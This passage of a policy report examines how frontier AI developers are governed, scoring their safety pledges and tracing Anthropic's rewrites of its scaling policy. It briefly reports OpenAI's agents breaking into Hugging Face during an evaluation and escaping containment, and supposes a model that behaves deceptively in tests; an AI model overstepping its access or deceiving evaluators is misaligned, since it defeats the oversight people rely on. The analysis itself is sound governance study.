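OpenAI's rule for safety and security issues is far stricter than Delaware's ordinary PBC law. Anthropic's directors may put profit ahead of safety if they have weighed both, whereas OpenAI's directors may not weigh profit at all on these issues. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) said that one aim was to put the mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests. However, OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety and security issue. A decision to release a model in March instead of June could be a safety decision, a commercial one or both, and the stricter duty applies only if it is about safety.

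The other weakness is that mostly the same people run both organisations. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the PBC's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second exception in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Aprill says of the directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help them oversee the company.

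Kolter has nevertheless given the best evidence so far that a guardian can affect releases. Testifying in Musk's suit against OpenAI, he said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony doesn't establish how long the delays were or what caused them. The committee also predates the restructuring, so the attorneys general may have had nothing to do with the delays. But the delays suggest that OpenAI released some models later than it would have without the committee, and there is no comparable evidence for Anthropic's trust.

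A power to halt releases is less useful when the danger arises before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The committee's remit includes development, but OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone had told the committee about the company's earlier failures to contain its agents.

### Companies without a guardian

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have no trust or foundation with power over their AI work. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation until it gave up that status in 2024. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders control enough votes to choose the board, while Microsoft's shareholders elect theirs in the ordinary way. These boards can still choose to be cautious, but nobody with a duty to the public can make them. A board that holds back a dangerous model can say that a disaster would hurt the shareholders too, and a court applying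 the business judgment rule would very likely accept that. A cautious board faces a legal problem only if it says openly that it is sacrificing shareholders' money for somebody else's benefit.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A body set up to protect a frontier AI developer's mission has used its strongest power only once. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

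Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had left with him, so that they could in effect rebuild OpenAI there. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them. The directors gave in, Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of those who had voted against him left the board. Microsoft then gained a non-voting board seat, which it later gave up.

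An independent review found that the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, but Fried and Reiter describe their reasons as apparently related in part to safety. If the review is right, the episode is weak evidence of whether directors will give up profit for safety, though it still shows what can happen when a guardian dismisses a popular chief executive.

The OpenAI board's legal powers worked as its founders had designed them. No court reinstated Altman, and Microsoft had no formal way to do so. The directors could legally have kept control of the company, but they backed down because it would not have been worth controlling without its employees. The capped-profit structure had kept investors from voting, but it could not stop employees from leaving. The 2025 restructuring has not changed this, and Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if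 they made the board dismiss Amodei.

Guardians might have more success delaying a model than removing a chief executive. The employees' threat to leave worked in 2023 partly because Altman had somewhere to take them and a rival with enough computing power was ready to pay. Hardly anyone would leave over a few weeks' delay to a model, which may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance. The crisis is therefore strong evidence against relying on a guardian to remove a chief executive, but much weaker evidence about whether one can delay a model.

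### Guardians who do too little or too much

The Harvard Law Review's chapter on amoral drift treats the crisis as a case of the pursuit of profit overriding the mission, with the pressure coming from employees and suppliers rather than stockholders. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, because they have no personal incentive to pursue the mission and everyone around them wants growth. But they argue that guardians may also do too much and harm both investors and the mission.

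Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Customers organised counter-boycotts, and several American states sold a total of almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in Unilever (Fortune, 2026). An activist investor also became involved, and the directors and Unilever fought each other in court.

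Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth, and that its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Ben & Jerry's directors had wanted to end those sales because they considered them contrary to their mission, but their actions made the sales permanent. Fried told Fortune that he had assumed nobody would copy such "an ill-considered arrangement".

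They see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, and some of the people reportedly most concerned about safety later left to start competing companies. OpenAI may therefore have become less safe.

It is hard to generalise from two cases. Unilever had other troubles in those years, including a failed £50 billion bid for a consumer health business, so the directors can't have caused its whole loss. Nobody knows how careful OpenAI would have been if Altman had stayed throughout, or if he had never come back. Both disputes also began with a sudden public move that the other side could not ignore, so we can learn less from them about guardians who intervene early, often and on a smaller scale.

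Other companies have separated control from profit more quietly. In Denmark, foundations own many businesses, and the foundations' boards usually choose their own members. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these companies generally perform as well financially as ordinary ones, often with less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on social benefits, but it is also fairly positive. However, few of these businesses have to outspend rivals, and a foundation that depends on its company's dividends has a financial reason not to give up too much profit for social benefits.

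Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's restructuring did little to reduce the danger, because the Foundation's directors still answer to no investor. They prefer Anthropic's kill switch, which lets stockholders abolish the trust, because they expect it to deter the trustees from doing too much. But the threat could just as easily deter trustees from acting when they should, since it gives them reason to avoid any fight the trust might lose, including one over a dangerous model. Both arguments therefore imply that Anthropic's trustees will be cautious about using their power, but they differ on whether this is a fault.

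### Who could delay a profitable model

Suppose each company has a finished model that would bring in $1 billion a month. Its safety staff have seen the model behave deceptively in tests and want three months to find out why. Its sales staff want to launch now, because the delay would cost $3 billion in revenue.

| Company | Who normally decides | Who could force the delay | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
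| Anthropic | Management | A majority of the board | A majority of the board; the founders and employees, if they overruled the trust |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates | The Safety and Security Committee, or the PBC's board | No investor; the Foundation's board, if it changed the committee |
| Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX | Management | The board, or the founders who control its election | The same founders |
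| Microsoft | Management | The board | The board, or shareholders if they elected a new one |

At any of these companies, a stockholder who sued over the delay or the launch would probably lose, as long as the directors had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg would in practice decide whether to delay for the public's sake or launch for the company's, and no other stockholder could outvote him.

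Anthropic's managers might never ask the board whether to delay a model's launch. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required them to. If the board did vote, the trust's four directors could outvote the three whom the founders elect and impose a delay. With one of the trust's seats empty, the vote could split three to three, and Amodei would have broken the tie under the rules before the listing. The trustees could not order a delay themselves. They could remove directors who had voted to launch, but the model might be on sale before the replacements first met.

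Under OpenAI's release framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. Kolter's committee could overrule them without asking the PBC's board, and Microsoft, Amazon and the other investors would have no vote. However, the Foundation's directors could change the committee's membership, and most of those directors also sit on the board of the company that would lose the $3 billion.

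If the committee did nothing, the directors would still have to ignore that $3 billion, provided the launch counted as a safety and security issue. An attorney general who suspected that they had considered the money could try to enforce the undertakings. But the directors would be unlikely to record revenue as their reason for launching the model. They could say that the tests were inconclusive, or that people would benefit from having the model sooner, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove that they had considered the money.

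## Scorecards of how far AI companies have kept their pledges

Outsiders can rarely find out what a company's board considered before a model's release, but they can compare the company's promises with what it later published. Researchers and campaigners have scored companies this way on several pledges. The most thorough scorecard covers the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House under President Biden.

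### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They all agreed to:

1. attack their own models to find dangers before release (known as red-teaming), with help from outside experts
2. share information about risks with governments and one another
3. protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it
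4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. report publicly what their models can and cannot do
7. do research on risks to society
8. support the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The White House set no penalty for breaking these commitments and no procedure for checking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the White House document. They then searched for what each company had published about its own conduct by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

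Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what they would protect them from.

The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, and the other nine companies scored roughly between 37% and 53%. Every company described its models' capabilities, but none earned the point for helping the public understand AI.

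### How one commitment became a score

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues scored this commitment on three indicators: whether a company keeps its weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. General statements about good cybersecurity did not count. The six companies with the highest overall scores did as follows.

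| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

Anthropic lost a point because it described tools for managing access in its safety framework but did not specifically say that it restricted access to its model weights. OpenAI received the same point for describing an internal service that controls who can access them. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

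The study's headline average for this commitment is 17%, but its detailed results give 23%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis software company that, as far as the researchers know, does not train frontier models. Palantir gets full marks by default in the detailed results, and scoring it zero instead produces the 17% average.

Default marks also explain why the companies appear to have done best on AI-generated audio and images, where they averaged 92%. A company that makes no audio or image models passes automatically. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way, and half of Palantir's 14 points came from default marks on the two commitments. Some scores therefore measure whether a promise applied to a company more than whether the company kept it.

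### Why a zero may mean silence

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough published evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. Salesforce, for instance, had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero in that category because there was no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

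A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it secures its model weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each of the three points, so others could probably say more without making theft easier. Their result is good evidence that the public cannot tell whether most signatories protect their weights, but much weaker evidence that the signatories fail to protect them.

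The scoring can also be too generous. Meta earned the child-protection point by partnering with two child-safety organisations, even though its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any helpful step because the commitment included no standard for weighing it against the company's other actions.

### Why a high score does not show that the pledge worked

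A company can score well for things it was already doing. Meta earned two points for a climate partnership and a free course on deep learning, and the researchers' sources for both date from 2022. Their source for Salesforce's point on protecting children is from 2019. A pledge signed in 2023 cannot have caused any of these. The study's automated searches also covered all of 2023, including the six months before anyone signed.

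Companies can earn other points through ordinary business. All 16 got the point for describing what their models can do, which may be because they want customers. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. The study can't test this because it has no scores from before the pledge or for companies that never signed.

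The indicator on sharing information with governments may offer better evidence of an effect. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned this point, by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. This was new conduct, since the institute did not exist when they made their commitments. The access could also reveal problems with their models, and accepting that risk made the agreements a more credible signal of commitment. But both companies had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and they might have made the agreements without the pledge.

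### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how safely they behave, including in areas where they have made no promises. The summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered.

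Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
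| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, but some of these changes were tiny. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and Meta reached its D+ by the same margin. The institute had also changed the test by adding a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to be explained by rounding. For xAI, the reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children. For the first time, the company also failed to return the survey.

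On existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The reviewers also flagged OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The White House commitment on outside red-teaming applies to public releases, so a company can keep it while its staff use a model that outsiders have not finished testing.

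The Future of Life Institute also concludes that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior", particularly at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Much of its evidence is about the companies' political conduct. The reviewers contrast Demis Hassabis's public warnings with Google's conduct on policy, which they call "largely uncooperative", and they criticise OpenAI for opposing or backtracking on state safety bills. They also found that Elon Musk had personally backed a California bill while xAI stayed largely silent.

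This is fair evidence that a chief executive's speeches are a poor guide to what the company's lobbyists will do. It does not show that any of the three broke a specific promise, because Hassabis's speeches rarely contain one. Stronger evidence of broken promises comes from the reviewers, who found that the four highest-graded companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies and also campaigns. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the 37 indicators it uses for grading is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing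 with the institute's politics without being any less careful.

The grades come from the seven reviewers, whom the institute picked for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But some also campaign on AI. One founded Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation, and another started the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The institute doesn't publish each reviewer's grades, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. A panel less worried about extinction would probably have given higher grades for existential safety. It seems less likely that it would have put Mistral above Anthropic, so the ranking seems more reliable than the grades.

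### Who kept the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise was far easier to check than most of the White House commitments because it specified a document and a deadline.

Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its first one a few days before the Seoul summit. These three companies had already met this part of the pledge when they made it, so it cannot have led them to write their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. That timing is among the better evidence that a voluntary pledge has changed AI companies' behaviour, although the companies also knew European rules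 were coming. xAI published only a draft that month and promised to finish it within three months, but did not do so until August.

By June 2026, five of the seven Seoul signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index had published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had not, 16 months after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and had no framework either. The institute warns against reading too much into the Chinese companies' lack of frameworks, because they answer to binding national rules and may see less point in voluntary pledges. This explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, which is French.

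The deadline may have forced some companies to write frameworks, but a published framework may not constrain a company much. The reviewers found that xAI's framework contains no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release, so its capability thresholds are "effectively non-binding". The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, but says its assessment of Anthropic relied on the company's answer to the survey.

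### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

All these scorecards depend on what companies choose to publish, and companies seem to be publishing less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness, including where their training data came from and how they track the effects of their models. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

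Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies that averaged about 22. Without those companies, the mean would have been about 50. But IBM and the business software company Writer improved their scores considerably on the harder test, while Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37.

The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on their own transparency also fell, from 74% of those the researchers approached in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting reports, so the researchers assembled its report themselves. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritize it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, a developer can become more secretive without expecting to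 lose much, which weakens any promise that only the company's reputation enforces.

This index measures how much an outsider could learn about a developer, which limits how well anyone can check the developer's pledges. A low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. OpenAI, Google and Amazon earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design, but the White House commitments never required them to disclose it.

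### Where the scorecards agree

Five of the best-known developers each appear in at least two of the three scorecards. Six companies have appeared in every edition of the transparency index, and the last column shows where each of the five developers ranks among those six, where possible.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety practices (Future of Life Institute) | Transparency (Stanford CRFM) |
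|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | In the top two of six |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | In the bottom two of six |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | C | In the middle two of six |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | In the bottom two of six |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | Joint last of all 13 |

Anthropic does well on all three scorecards, Google always scores higher than Meta, and xAI is at or near the bottom of every scorecard that includes it. OpenAI's results depend on what is being measured. It publishes long reports on its safety tests, which raised its score on the White House commitments, but it discloses little about how it builds its models. IBM's results vary even more. It had the highest score in the transparency index's history but only 53% on the White House commitments, with no points for red-teaming or protecting model weights.

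The scorecards draw on many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. A company that writes unusually good reports about mediocre safety work could do well on several of them at once. The White House study also took its method from an earlier edition of the transparency index, and Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both.

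The White House pledge also should not be credited with the gap between xAI and the companies that signed. Apple signed the pledge but scored 13%. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index despite signing both the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

### Does the Paris Call fix the faults?

Wang and colleagues drew three lessons from the White House commitments. Pledges should specify exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove that it has done so. They should suit the company's business, since a company without models has no model weights to protect. They should also require companies to report publicly on what they have done, for instance six months after signing.

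The French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, which was a chance to apply these lessons. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it. The companies promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their systems, to share alerts about serious incidents, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

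The promises on shutdown and alerts are easier to check than "protecting children". An inspector could ask to see a shutdown mechanism work. After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, other signatories would know whether the company responsible had warned them, and when. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company skip outside testing by saying that none was appropriate. The signatories also set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc that the call lacks teeth.

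The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, also spreads responsibility widely, stating that "We all have a role in protecting our societies". It rightly adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, but a scorer needs to know what each company has to do. Macron had asked for more, and Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports him as saying that participants in his talks with governments and AI developers supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

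The promise on testing would be much easier to score if it were reworded to require each company to publish, on the day it releases a model, which outsiders tested it, how many days they had and whether they were free to report their findings. Anyone could then check compliance without access to confidential information. If the companies had also published these facts about the last few models they released before signing, a later scorecard could show whether their testing had changed.

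The list of Paris Call signatories is a poor guide to which companies will be careful. Mistral has signed the call without having published the framework it promised in Seoul. Google and Meta published theirs but have not signed the call. The governments of the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, have not signed it either.

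## How the companies' safety frameworks have been rewritten

Frontier AI developers have repeatedly revised their safety frameworks. Comparing the published versions shows what a company promised when a danger was remote and what it promised once its models came close to posing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest history, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

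### Anthropic's original promise to pause

The first version consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 required much stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

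Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The action was clear and the condition fairly clear, although Anthropic itself would judge whether a model had reached a threshold. The company also kept the right to change the rules. In its announcement, reposted on a forum as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, it called the commitments its "current best guess" and said the board would have to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

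Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start, and the company later widened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, compares the two wordings. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, under a clause in a footnote, it could do so if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to press the American government to act. The broader exception was in place for 16 months before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

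### Early revisions

In October 2024, Anthropic also doubled the maximum time between full rounds of testing to six months. Frequent deadlines had left staff less time to improve the tests, and the company had finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) lists that lapse in its public record of revisions, along with three others that it considered minor. The company also replaced tests fixed in advance, which could miss new dangers, with a requirement to argue that a model was still well short of each threshold. But outsiders can more easily catch a company ignoring a failed test than making a weak argument.

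In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to have tests ready for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by technically sophisticated employees. Eight days later it launched its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), however, describes confusion about what the standard required. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy and is married to the company's president, recalls that some people believed Anthropic was aiming to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. He thinks this was unrealistic in the time available.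 If he is right, the revision removed a requirement that, as those people understood it, Anthropic would probably have missed.

### What replaced the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, probably including states. Its own plans for such models include ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work and systematic tests of the models' behaviour. The new version weakens Anthropic's promises about future safeguards, though Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any already in place.

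Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, it has to explain how large the remaining risk is and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It also now sets goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls "not hard commitments" but promises to grade itself on in public. By April it had met two of these goals, one of which was to launch the security research projects.

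Anthropic must have outsiders review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete text and can publish their criticisms.

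The promises to delay a model now depend on competitors. This table follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | To require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
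| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' safeguards | Yes, until it does |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider pausing" | No |

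The last row describes the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. The promise in the first row no longer applies if a rival is close, and the promise in the second no longer applies if even one rival is careless. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it only if they do more or it has a clear lead.

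Anthropic has kept one procedural check for a close race with rivals. If its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that they pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The company must also publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that a developer which pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a future race.

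Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement, drawn more from experience. The company had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it could clearly show governments that a danger had arrived. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and it couldn't use those tests to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile the American government had moved towards promoting AI rather than restricting it. Some of the highest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that meeting its top standard for protecting model weights would probably require help from national security agencies.

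Karnofsky's other reason is more awkward for Anthropic. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing, "potentially for years", or doing something with a similar effect. Everyone involved knew that declaring a threshold crossed could be extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

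This is unusually good evidence about whether the promise constrained Anthropic, because staff would have felt little pressure from a rule that everyone expected to ignore. Karnofsky also says the policy improved Anthropic's defences against people who try to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Those defences needed work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved them without something very like the policy. He helped to invent such policies, so he has an interest in saying this, but he also admits he is unsure whether the defences were worth the effort.

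However, Karnofsky does not believe that such a policy would make any frontier developer slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, the old promise made Anthropic build safeguards that it could finish in time, but it would not have made the company pause for long when the safeguards were not achievable.

### A threshold that kept moving

Until February 2026, Anthropic's first threshold for automated AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing aims of its own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February the company announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It added that confirming this was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked.

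Two weeks later Anthropic removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. It had already begun publishing reports on whether its models might sabotage its work, and the new Risk Reports cover much of the same material. But a model's ability to replace a junior researcher no longer obliges Anthropic to argue that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic then redefined the higher threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI has plausibly doubled the overall pace of progress. A constant pace does not meet this second test, even if progress would have been only a quarter as fast without AI.

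Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. A steady pace may be less alarming than an accelerating one, but both of the table's promises to delay, and the automatic requirement for outside review, apply only to models that have crossed this threshold. Anthropic narrowed the threshold a month after disclosing that Claude was writing most of its internal code.

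Other revisions since February have strengthened Anthropic's commitments, at least in part. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In May it broadened the threshold for new biological weapons in one respect and narrowed it in another. The threshold now covers weapons about as deadly as COVID-19, rather than only far deadlier ones, but a model must be able to substitute for scarce world-class specialists to meet it, whereas earlier it only had to help a weapons team significantly. In July Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction, but it also stopped showing the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and now guarantees that at least 200 employees can see them.

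### The dispute over a broken promise

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0. They thought that the old promise had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report and then justifying the release will not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports.

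They became more positive after studying the details, particularly because they thought the Roadmap and the Risk Reports would make Anthropic more transparent. The loss of the promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave a promise in place that it would not follow. But they note that Anthropic could have made other promises without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability.

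Others felt misled. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited outsiders to hold it accountable. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

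The underlying disagreement is whether a company has promised anything if it can amend the promise at will. One participant argued that the old text was clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that amending it later did not change that. A critic replied that the real condition was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. Before version 3.0 of the policy, a reader had already argued in a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly.

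By Anthropic's own assessments, it never had a model that required a pause under the old rules, so it withdrew the promise to pause before it had to act on it. This is different from breaking the promise, but the difference may not matter much to someone who joined the company because of it. People who relied on the 2023 version have the strongest complaint, because that version made an exception only for emergencies.

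The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, renewed criticism of Anthropic on 18 November 2026 with a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the end of Anthropic's pause commitment. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

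The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what a safe company would do. Their verdict is also compatible with Anthropic's C+ from the Future of Life Institute, the highest grade of any developer, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not be safe.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and its 2026 rewrite

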